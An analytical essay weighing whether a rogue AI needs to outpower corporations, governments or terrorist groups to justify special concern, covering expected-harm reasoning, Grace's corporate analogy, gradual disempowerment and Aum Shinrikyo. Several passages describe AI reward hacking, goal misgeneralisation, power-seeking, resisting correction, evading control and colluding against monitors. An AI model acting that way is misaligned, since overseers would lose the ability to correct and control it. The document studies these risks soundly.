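# Must a rogue AI be more powerful than corporations or terrorist groups to warrant special concern?

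## What is being compared, and what would make a concern "special"?

A rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of them, that acts outside the control of any person or organisation, towards ends its developers did not intend. Some researchers think a rogue AI could cause a catastrophe and want companies and governments to prepare for one. Sceptics ask why AI should be singled out when the world already has powerful organisations with bad motives. Corporations have gone on selling products they knew to be deadly, governments have starved and shot their own citizens, and terrorist groups kill strangers on purpose. The larger of these organisations have far more money, staff and weapons than any AI system acting on its own, and humanity has coped with them, if sometimes badly. Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, has made this argument using corporations as her example. People who do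 single out AI answer that power is only one of the things that make an actor dangerous. Whether that answer works depends a good deal on how we define "more powerful" and "special concern", which are both ambiguous.

Definitions of "rogue" also vary. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. This makes a rogue AI dangerous by definition, which partly settles the comparison with corporations in advance. Official documents tend to use the term "loss of control" instead. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *AI Loss of Control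 Incident Management* (2026) uses a stricter definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by Bengio, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in the opening paragraph is looser than that. It includes even a system that escapes a test environment and that engineers switch off an hour later, so it leaves open how much harm a rogue AI could do, which is the matter in dispute.

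Capability is also different from power. Capability is what a system can do when it tries, such as finding a flaw in software or planning a project. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes against opposition, and it takes money, hardware, allies and legal standing as well as capability. A gifted strategist in solitary confinement has almost no power, while an heir with little capability can have a great deal of it through a controlling stake in an oil company.

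### More powerful in what sense?

People who say that an AI is or is not "more powerful" than a corporation may be comparing any of three things. The first is individual capability, which compares one running copy of a system with one skilled person. The second is total resources, meaning all the money, machines, people and influential contacts an actor can draw on. Sceptics are right that a large corporation has far more of these than any AI acting alone. The third is dominance, the ability to defeat all opposition.

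The best-known AI disaster scenarios assume that the AI becomes dominant. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe the usual sequence, in which an AI improves its own intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the AI eventually exceeds human ability by so much that it can anticipate and counter every attempt to control it. No corporation or terrorist group has ever had such an advantage over the rest of the world.

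An actor can easily rank high on one of the three comparisons and low on another. An army of unremarkable soldiers can overrun a country, and an AI could beat every human programmer at finding software flaws while owning nothing. A serious loss of control also doesn't require dominance. The *International AI Safety Report* includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" as well as cases where it is "impossible", and only the latter suggest an unbeatable opponent. A program that kept copying itself onto badly secured machines might be ruinously expensive to remove even if it lost every direct confrontation.

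### Special in what sense?

Special concern means attention or safeguards beyond those that existing organised threats receive. Someone who calls for it could be claiming that rogue AI carries greater expected harm than those threats, that it needs different safeguards, or that it deserves extra attention. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

A threat can need its own safeguards even if it is smaller than other threats. Hospitals keep radioactive sources under separate rules, although infections kill far more patients. The need for separate safeguards depends on whether existing checks work. A check is anything that stops an actor from doing harm it could otherwise do, such as law, rivals, deterrence or dependence on other people. Fines deter companies because they need money, and prison deters people because they have lives to lose. It is not obvious that either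 would deter an AI program, even one much weaker than a company.

AI developers' safety rules already follow this logic. The frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* tie safeguards to what a model can do, not to how it compares with a corporation. OpenAI rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. At the "Critical" rating, the company is to halt further development until its safeguards meet a set standard. Many people seem to mean something close to this distinction between more of a familiar harm and a new route to harm when they call a concern "special". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* instead draws the line at severity, and holds that loss-of-control scenarios merit different treatment and urgency when they reach the catastrophic or existential level.

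A rogue AI can warrant different safeguards without being more powerful than corporations or terrorist groups, as long as it can escape the checks that hold them. To pose greater expected harm, it needs enough capability to have some real chance of success, which may still be far less than a corporation has. Whether it warrants extra attention depends on how much attention the threat already receives and how much good more would do. Dominance matters mainly to the narrower claim that the harm would be permanent.

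### The distraction argument

Extra attention has to come from somewhere, and many critics think it comes from people whom AI is already harming. An editorial in *Nature* in 2023, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called the talk of catastrophe a diversion by people who themselves invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this "distraction argument" from such statements as follows:

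1. Talk of existential risk from AI (for them, the risk of human extinction) has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation; it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future; and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
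3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute each of the four effects. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted both the money and the worry. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing risks down. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears eager to keep the public focused on existential risk. Google's chief executive publicly called the biased output of an image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline, while whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using contracts to stop staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. On legislation, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is zero-sum,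 though they concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may reduce present harms without reducing existential risk.

The reply about investment seems right. The reply about legislation was always weak, because it rests largely on one governor's choices and one presidential order, and it is now out of date. California has since passed SB 53, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and incident reporting. Lawmakers have therefore taken some steps to address the risks of the most advanced systems, but this does not show that victims of deepfakes lost anything as a result.

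*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, however, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was at the edge of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in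 the larger third experiment.

This is good evidence about what members of the public say shortly after reading headlines. The distraction argument is mostly about officials, funders and journalists, who, unlike survey respondents, have to divide limited time and money among risks. An official who spends an hour on rogue AI can't spend it on bank supervision or counter-terrorism. Anyone asking for that hour should give some reason to think it will do more good on rogue AI, and that reason has to start with how much harm to expect.

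### Expected harm

For any actor and any given catastrophe:

expected harm = chance the actor attempts it × chance it succeeds × harm if it does

Power directly affects only the last two factors. A stronger actor is more likely to succeed and may do more damage when it does. Whether it tries at all depends on its aims and the checks on it.

"Attempt" needs a broad reading here, because Bengio worries mostly about harm that arises as a by-product, when a system pursues some other goal and people are in the way. In the formula, an actor attempts a catastrophe if it sets out on a course of action that would cause one, whether or not it wants that result.

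The figures in the following table are invented and aren't estimates of the real odds. Every row concerns the same catastrophe, a million deaths, over the same period.

| Actor | Chance of attempting | Chance of success if it tries | Combined chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Terrorist group | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
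| Rogue AI | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The corporation is the most able of the three to kill a million people, but it is the least dangerous because it has almost no reason to kill its customers. The terrorist group is eager to do so but has very little ability (a later chapter covers the record of such groups). The AI is 100 times less likely than the corporation to succeed if it tries, but 10,000 times more likely to try, so it carries 100 times the risk. In general, a weaker actor carries the greater risk whenever its lead in willingness is proportionally larger than its shortfall in ability.

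The ranking depends on the AI's assumed 1 in 100 chance of making an attempt. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the AI would be level with the terrorist group, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be level with the corporation. At the corporation's own figure of 1 in 1,000,000, the AI's combined chance would fall to one in a billion, a hundredth of the corporation's. A sceptic can therefore accept the formula and every other number in the table and still conclude that rogue AI warrants less concern than an ordinary large company.

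Power does affect the first factor indirectly, since an actor that expects to fail may not try, and a patient one may wait until it is stronger. Ability also always matters, because if the AI had no chance of success, its aims would not matter.

### Why an AI might attempt it

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its aims line by line. They score its behaviour, and an automatic process strengthens whatever scores well. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells some standard examples of what can go wrong, although he doubts that they prove much. One agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each of them, was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Researchers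 call this reward mis-specification. A system can also learn the wrong aim from a sensible score, which is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to collect keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests.

Buckets and keys are harmless, but Bengio and many others have argued for a further step that is worrying. More computing power, more control over its surroundings and freedom from interruption will help an agent achieve almost any goal, so it may adopt these as subgoals. A system with a slightly wrong aim would then have a reason to resist people who try to correct it. Bengio also describes a simpler route, in which a person deliberately gives a capable system a murderous goal, though this is ordinary misuse as long as the person stays in charge.

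Thorstad thinks this reasoning has a gap. He points out that he has plenty of uses for money, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that power would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power, much less that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He argues that his opponents have good grounds only for the weaker claims. The toy examples come from very simple systems, whereas a language model has absorbed a great deal of human moral understanding. He told GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral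 reasons.

The gap is real, but a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it will do when using tools over a long task. Thorstad also attacks the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be *likely* to seek catastrophic power, which the formula doesn't require. In the table, a chance of 1 in 100 is enough to put the AI well ahead, and an argument that something is not likely does not bring its probability down to 1 in 10,000. Thorstad could fairly answer that nobody is justified in assigning even 1 in 100 without a good argument for the danger.

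*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes AI systems' abilities to undermine human control from their propensity, meaning how often and why they use those abilities. It finds evidence that current systems do use such abilities in certain scenarios, but cautions that this evidence concerns particular component abilities and does not show that these systems could bring about a full loss of control. The chance of some kind of attempt is therefore not zero, though attempting a minor evasion is very different from attempting a catastrophe.

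Researchers disagree widely about the rest. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, called the idea of AI systems escaping control and destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

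Surveys find that AI researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely. AI Impacts, which runs the largest series, surveyed published AI researchers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer gave a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 per cent, and about half of the respondents gave less than 10. Only a tenth of the people invited replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in an earlier round because many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective.

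*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected ratings from 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. None of these figures can simply replace the invented 1 in 100, because they cover misuse and accidents as well as rogue systems, and they combine the chance of an attempt with the chance of success. Two experts who both answer 10 per cent may therefore disagree about how likely an attempt is and how likely it is to succeed.

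## Does the case for fearing rogue AI apply equally to corporations and governments?

Surveys can't establish how likely a rogue AI is to attempt a catastrophe, so the dispute depends on the argument for expecting an attempt. Katja Grace tested that argument by applying it to corporations, which people have observed for much longer than AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's, and a large corporation can do things no individual can. If these traits were enough to make AI a threat to humanity's survival, corporations should be one too, but few people think they are.

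### Grace's substitution

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins by setting out the argument she wants to test ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). By superhuman AI she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The argument has three premises:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it acts so as to bring about particular outcomes.
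2. The outcomes these systems aim for will probably be about as bad, for humans, as an empty universe.
3. If most of the systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it, either quickly or by slowly gathering power and resources.

Each premise has reasons behind it. Goal-directed systems are useful, so companies will want to sell them. Nobody knows how to specify human values fully, and a goal that works well for a while may turn deadly later. Grace gives the example of a system that aims only to maximise a company's revenue. It might earn the company money for some time and then, once it had enough influence, pursue revenue in ways that plainly harm society. The reason given for the third premise is that greater intelligence is supposed to bring greater power.

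In the last part of the essay, Grace applies the argument about superhuman AI systems to corporations. Corporations are goal-directed because goal-directed firms make money. Nobody knows how to write all human values into a company's aims either, and maximising revenue is a real goal rather than an imaginary one. A large corporation is also more capable than any one person, so power and resources should flow towards it. It seems to follow that corporations will very likely take the future away from humans and ruin it. Grace accepts that the argument applies to real problems with corporations. But people do not generally consider those problems existential threats, and human groups have kept them more or less under control, so some premise must be weaker than it looks.

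*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published in 2024 by Grace's research group, AI Impacts, summarizes the objection. The argument from competent AI systems with bad goals appears to apply to human groups such as corporations, so supporters of the argument need to explain why those groups are not an existential risk.

This objection is a fair demand for an explanation. It shows that the three premises, as they stand, do not establish their conclusion, but it does not show that AI is safe or identify the faulty premise. Grace anticipates the replies that corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, that they aren't clever enough, or that they don't pursue their goals consistently enough. She answers that the case for AI risk would then have to mention these features and show that AI differs in them. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern,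 though she doesn't see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

Her substitution is less exact than it looks. She says that a couple of parts of the original argument do not carry over to corporations but don't seem integral. One of them is the claim that machine learning tends to produce systems whose goals differ from the ones their developers trained them for, and the second premise relies heavily on that claim. A corporation gets its aims from founders, directors and shareholders, and however greedy those people are, they would hate an empty universe. A defender of the AI argument can therefore say that the corporate version fails at the second premise, where the AI version is strongest.

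Grace doubts that the case is strong for AI either. Image generators learn from photographs and almost never leave the nose off a face, and she sees no clear reason to expect larger errors from a system that learns human values from examples. Critics reply that a system might instead learn to produce whatever looks good to the people who score it, an error that more examples of the same kind would not fix.

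Grace's observation that corporations haven't destroyed the world also doesn't rule out a serious risk. If they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, humanity would still have an 86 per cent chance of getting through 150 years unharmed, yet the risk over the next century would be nearly 10 per cent. The record does count against a much higher risk, because at 1 in 50 a year the chance of surviving 150 years would be only about 5 per cent. The observation is therefore good evidence that catastrophe isn't "overwhelmingly likely" but weak evidence against "reasonable concern", which is close to Grace's own conclusion.

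### Corporations as artificial agents

The comparison is older than Grace's essay, and Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, thought it reflected badly on corporations. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, he argued that corporations already meet a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Corporations also store knowledge, make plans and reason about how to carry them out. A large corporation is distinct from even its most powerful members. Apple, for example, fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers put governments, churches and unions in the same "genus".

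Several features of corporations that Kuipers describes now appear in warnings about AI. A corporation has no fixed lifespan, so its wealth can compound for longer than any human life. People can easily create, split or merge corporations, and use dummy companies to hide who is responsible. Kuipers also argued that a corporation has no conscience of its own, since it probably feels no shame or guilt. He feared that humans would be subjugated rather than driven extinct, leaving them in roughly the position of chickens and dairy cows, though he thought people could avoid this. He considered the risk of hostile robots taking over the world very small.

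Corporations have long been able to exist indefinitely and multiply, which is a serious objection to the claim that these abilities make AI special. The parallel with copying is loose, however, because a newly registered company has no staff or skills, whereas a new copy of an AI system can do whatever the original could.

Kuipers also disputed the common belief that the law requires companies to put profit above everything else. He reviewed American court decisions and concluded that directors may consider employees, customers and the community as long as they can justify doing so by shareholders' long-term interests. If he is right, corporate goals are more open to correction than the second premise of Grace's corporate version allows.

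Corporations also improve themselves by hiring better analysts, buying faster computers and paying for AI research, and a software company can use its current programming tools to write its next ones. By 2012, sceptics were arguing that if self-improving intelligence leads to an intelligence explosion, organisations should already have had one.

Whether that follows depends on how much each round of improvement helps the next. If each round yields a fraction *r* of the previous round's gain, the total gain is 1/(1 − *r*) times the first. The total is twice the first gain when *r* is 0.5, and ten times when *r* is 0.9. It grows without limit only if *r* is 1 or more. The history of business suggests that *r* is below 1 for organisations of people, but it could be different for software. Grace also argues, against those who expect an explosion, that finding a feedback loop doesn't show that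 it is fast.

### Work that people cannot share out

The fullest list of differences is in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. The entry argues that corporations greatly outperform individuals only where many people can work on separate parts of a task at once. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little more than pick its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large crowd who chose their moves together over the internet. The entry regards corporate strategy as closer to Go than to aircraft design, and adds that companies are often worse strategists than their cleverest employee.

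Adding people helps little with tasks of this sort. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If 100 people each suggest one idea and the group always picks the best, the chosen idea will score about 75 on average. With 1,000 people the average would rise to about 82, and with a million only to about 99. Real groups do worse, because colleagues tend to think of the same things and managers don't always recognise the best idea.

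AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, similarly argues that corporations resemble only one of the three kinds of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in his book *Superintelligence*. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Collective superintelligence comes from many minds working together, and quality superintelligence thinks at a higher level than humans can. Corporations are closest to the collective kind, since they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, although Bostrom reserves the term for groups far more powerful than any that exist. They lack speed, because no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and quality, because ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

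AI systems in 2026 can already do some work much faster than corporations or governments. A model can produce a page of prose or a short working program in seconds, which no human department could match however it was organised. Governments can restrain corporations partly because corporations are slow too. A merger takes months, so a regulator has time to go to court, but there would be no such opportunity to stop a break-in that software completes overnight. Speed helps less with anything that has to happen outside a computer, such as building a factory or waiting for an official to answer a letter. Defenders may also speed up. AI Impacts notes that AI tools will probably raise the pace at which humans can take part in events.

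An advantage in quality is easiest to demonstrate in games. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, which Arbital's imaginary Go-playing company could not do. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could improve by playing against itself. Mathematics and programming allow similar practice because a computer can often check the answers, but it can't check in the same way whether a plan would outwit a government. AlphaGo shows that a machine can surpass every human at a task that people can't divide among themselves, but we can't infer from this whether machines could do the same in political strategy.

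AlphaGo also complicates the comparison, because a corporation built it. Arbital compares AI with organisations of people alone, but real corporations now use AI. A company that can run fast, clever software has closed part of the gap in speed and quality. A rogue system would face companies and governments whose own AI might be just as good, with far more hardware to run it on. The remaining differences are therefore a poor reason to expect a rogue AI to beat a well-equipped corporation, though they are a better reason to doubt that we can predict its behaviour from that of past corporations, which were limited to the speed of human thought.

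### Redesigning the mind itself

No corporation can rewire its employees' brains. According to Arbital, very few have even set up internal prediction markets, where employees bet on how projects will turn out, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. Attempts at deeper reform tend to end in bureaucracy.

AI developers, by contrast, redesign machine minds with every new model, and they use their current models to help. As of 2026, this difference mostly benefits the developers, who own the chips and decide what to train. A system that had escaped their control would need its own large data centre to train a better version of itself, or would have to interfere with its successor's training from inside the company. A later chapter discusses how fast these improvements come.

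The rest of Arbital's list describes a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and its fast thinking could turn a two-month lead over rival projects into an unbeatable one. It might make up for its lack of resources by solving protein folding and developing its own organisms. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since made great progress on one part of that problem, predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. This gave biologists a very useful tool but didn't give any AI power over anyone. Making a new organism also takes laboratories, supplies and many failed experiments. AlphaFold doesn't refute Arbital's claim, which is about what a much stronger system might do with such knowledge, but it does show that a scientific breakthrough can be far from a strategic advantage.

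Some people who replied to Grace put less weight on any single item in the list. They accept that an AI only slightly more capable than the best human might not be very dangerous. But they argue that people will want AI to do things that all of humanity currently can't, such as preventing every disease, and will keep building more capable systems until some could overpower everybody. Corporations have no clear way to reach that point, because each employs a small share of humanity and has to spend considerable effort coordinating people who only partly share its aims.

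This reply gives Grace the kind of explanation she asked for, but it assumes that defences will fall behind. An AI capable enough to overpower humanity in 2026 might not be capable enough ten years later, as people gain experience and use trustworthy AI systems to watch the others. This monitoring would fail if the systems colluded, and copies of one model might collude more easily than rival companies do. Nobody yet knows whether defences will keep up. The reply also addresses only dominance, and a serious loss of control could happen without it.

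### What holds corporations back

Corporations face pressure from rivals of equal size, larger alliances, governments, the public and trading partners they can't do without. Much of this pressure falls on managers personally. In an example from Arbital, a company assassinates a rival's chief executive. The company might profit, but most of the benefit would go to people other than the managers who took the legal risk, so fear of prison may deter managers from crimes that would benefit the company.

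AI Impacts suggests that people could avoid being overpowered by AI systems in the same way they avoid being overpowered by companies more competent than they are, by keeping track of which ones have proved trustworthy and making them compete for users. This is a sensible way to manage AI products, but it would work much less well on a rogue AI, which has no customers to lose. It would still depend on other people's electricity, chips and networks, and in 2026 this dependence is probably the check that carries over best from corporations to AI.

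A corporation's employees also limit the harm it can do. Arbital concedes that tobacco companies have acted psychopathically towards the outside world, but notes that they consist entirely of humans, who might balk at being turned into paperclips. A corporation will almost certainly fail to carry out an order that would kill its directors, its staff and their children.

This is a good explanation of why corporations haven't wiped out humanity, but it gives much less reason to think they won't kill other people. Members reliably restrain an organization when they would be harmed themselves, but much less so when the harm would fall on strangers. Employees of tobacco companies, for example, did not refuse to sell cigarettes. An AI system has no body or children to protect, so it may lack even the reliable part of this check, unless training has given it something that serves the same purpose.

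Governments are also part of the reason corporations have not done more harm. They do not allow companies to keep nuclear weapons or, in most places, armies. The East India Company, which did have an army, used it to conquer much of India.

### Governments as the better comparison

If the worry is about very powerful agents, governments seem a better test of it than corporations. The governments of the United States and China are far stronger than any firm, and governments have killed far more people than any company has. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. His total is probably too high, since it includes roughly 62 million for the Soviet Union, well above what most historians now accept. Even half of it would exceed the battle deaths of both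 world wars combined. Governments have also built nuclear arsenals that many people regard as a serious danger to civilisation, and false alarms have brought those weapons close to use more than once.

This record weakens Grace's argument in one respect. Her method depends on reaching a conclusion that nobody believes, so that readers go back to find the mistake. This works for corporations, because the conclusion that they threaten everyone looks absurd. The same conclusion about governments does not look absurd, because powerful governments with bad goals have done enormous harm and many people already think that nuclear-armed states could destroy civilisation. Someone arguing that AI might kill millions could cite governments as a precedent.

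But Grace was testing a more extreme conclusion, about a future roughly as bad as an empty universe. No government has brought that about. None has ruled the whole world, and the worst regimes have fallen or at least become less murderous. On extinction and permanent loss of control, the record of governments supports her argument much as the record of corporations does, though less strongly. Anyone who takes her essay as a reason to relax about lesser catastrophes is relying on the comparison with corporations, which is more reassuring than the one with governments.

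Strength alone also poorly predicts which governments killed most heavily. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia, a small and very poor country, for less than four years and caused the deaths of roughly a fifth or more of its people. Far stronger states of the time did nothing comparable to their own populations. The Khmer Rouge had removed every domestic check on its power, including courts, markets, religion and a free press. The check that ended its rule came from outside, when Vietnam invaded and captured the capital in January 1979.

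Cambodia is therefore a precedent both for a weak actor doing terrible harm where nothing restrains it and for a stronger neighbour stopping it. A rogue AI would hold no territory and command no police force, so it would start without the local supremacy that made the Cambodian killings possible. But it would also have no capital city that an opponent could capture to stop it.

### When machines replace the staff

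Governments need people to carry out their orders. Enough people usually do, as the death tolls show, but sometimes they refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on people is a large part of what keeps institutions tied to human interests. Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control, but a more basic constraint is that companies and states can't function if their workers, soldiers and officials stop cooperating.

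AI that can replace those people weakens the constraint. Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment," a slow process in which companies replace workers and then decision-makers with AI, machine-made content increasingly shapes culture, and states come to rely on efficient AI administration that leaves citizens little part in governing. This can happen without any system going rogue. Each may do exactly what its owner asks while the institutions gradually stop serving people whose work they no longer need. This danger is different from rogue AI as defined here, but it changes the comparison, because Grace relied on the record of corporations and governments that still needed people.

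Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this picture is sociologically thin because Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the process worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. In their account, society therefore slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people respond to what they believe is happening, as depositors do when they rush to withdraw their money from a bank they expect to fail. If people come to believe that AI is pushing them aside, they may organise against it well before the process is complete, and the resulting conflict could redirect or reverse that process.

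That seems right about the early stages, and people have certainly resisted past technologies. But a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that workers would lose that leverage, people would have to recognise the danger and resist while most of them still had jobs. Jedlička's objection makes an unopposed slide less likely, but it doesn't show that opposition would succeed.

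AI staff might also refuse unethical requests, since developers train models to do so, and a team of such models might be more scrupulous than an ordinary office. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave as ethically in teams as they do alone. The researchers gave 12 tasks to teams of AI agents and to single agents in two settings, a consultancy that proposed solutions to business problems and a software team that built products. The teams were better at meeting the business goals but worse at following the ethical rules that developers had trained the models to obey. The gap remained when the researchers excluded cases in which a model refused the task, and human raters who didn't know which system had produced the work found the same gap.

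Transcripts of the agents' work suggested two causes. When a team divided up a task, each agent reasoned about its own part and lost sight of ethical limits on the whole. Agents that behaved well also failed to correct those that didn't. Both failings are common in human offices, and the experiment compared AI teams with single AI agents rather than with human staff, so it doesn't show whether replacing people would make an organisation worse. But it is evidence against assuming that an organisation of well-behaved models will itself behave well. It is also evidence against Arbital's picture of perfectly coordinated copies, at least for current systems, although poor coordination made these teams less ethical without making them less effective.

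Kuipers had hoped that corporations might make up for having no conscience by drawing on the moral sense of their human members instead of overriding it for profit. He also imagined a fully automated corporation, perhaps a financial one, with no human workers or even shareholders. Such a corporation could have the money and legal standing that a rogue AI lacks, but it would have no employees who could refuse an order.

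## Why have terrorist groups done limited damage, and would the same limits hold an AI?

A terrorist group is nearly the opposite of a fully automated corporation. It is usually poor and always illegal, and its members have already agreed to kill. Governments nevertheless single out these weak groups for special measures. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which requires every member state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. A 2004 resolution requires them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Governments evidently respond to hostile aims and to people whom ordinary punishments may not deter, not only to power.

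Governments could be wrong to do this, because terrorism kills few people compared with other threats. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, 2,944 attacks killed 5,582 people in 2025, the lowest toll in data going back to 2007 and about half the 2015 peak of 10,882. Four groups caused 70 per cent of the deaths, and only 1 per cent happened outside countries affected by conflict. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, which is about as many every seven hours as terrorism killed in all of 2025.

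Single attacks vary much more than yearly totals. The deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 people, and the deadliest of 2023 killed over 1,100. The worst on record, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000, about 0.3 per cent of the million deaths assumed in the earlier table of invented odds. The toll is low partly because terrorist groups get special treatment. Security services foiled 68 per cent of the adult-only plots that the Institute for Economics & Peace counted between 2022 and 2025, so a low toll doesn't show that the precautions were unnecessary. But the groups' own limits explain most of it, and one group shows this especially well because it had far more money than most and wanted mass death.

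### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that by 1995 had about 10,000 followers in Japan and perhaps three times as many in Russia. Estimates of its assets range from a few hundred million dollars to about a billion. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalyptic war was coming and that his followers would survive it. The cult came to see mass killing as a way to hasten that war and bring down the Japanese state.

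The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, counting one victim of each attack who died many years later. The subway attack also injured thousands. Aum spent years on biological weapons too, but they are not known to have killed anyone. The standard account, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), draws on interviews with the cult's members, some of them on death row.

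Several weaknesses kept the toll far below the cult's ambitions. Asahara gave the weapons work to loyal insiders instead of looking for the best people, and his chief biologist had trained in a different branch of biology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said when he presented the study that the biological work needed "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Fear of the police also hampered the cult considerably. In January 1995 a newspaper reported suspicious chemical traces near its compound, and Aum destroyed most of its stock. Two months later its leaders expected a raid within days, so they prepared the subway attack in a hurry.

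Philipp Bleek, a specialist in weapons proliferation, notes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that the cult's biological programme is one of only two known non-state efforts of its kind, and that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate or to conclude that such groups always fail. Police raids and arrests stopped Aum, which might have done better with a few more years. Its case does show that money, thousands of followers and a murderous aim are not enough without skill, secrecy and time.

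### Willing recruits

Most people won't help kill strangers, and Aum trusted only a small inner circle with its weapons. Recruiters also depend on grievances they can't easily create. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that 71 per cent of recruits to violent extremist groups in sub-Saharan Africa cited human rights abuses by state security forces as their tipping point.

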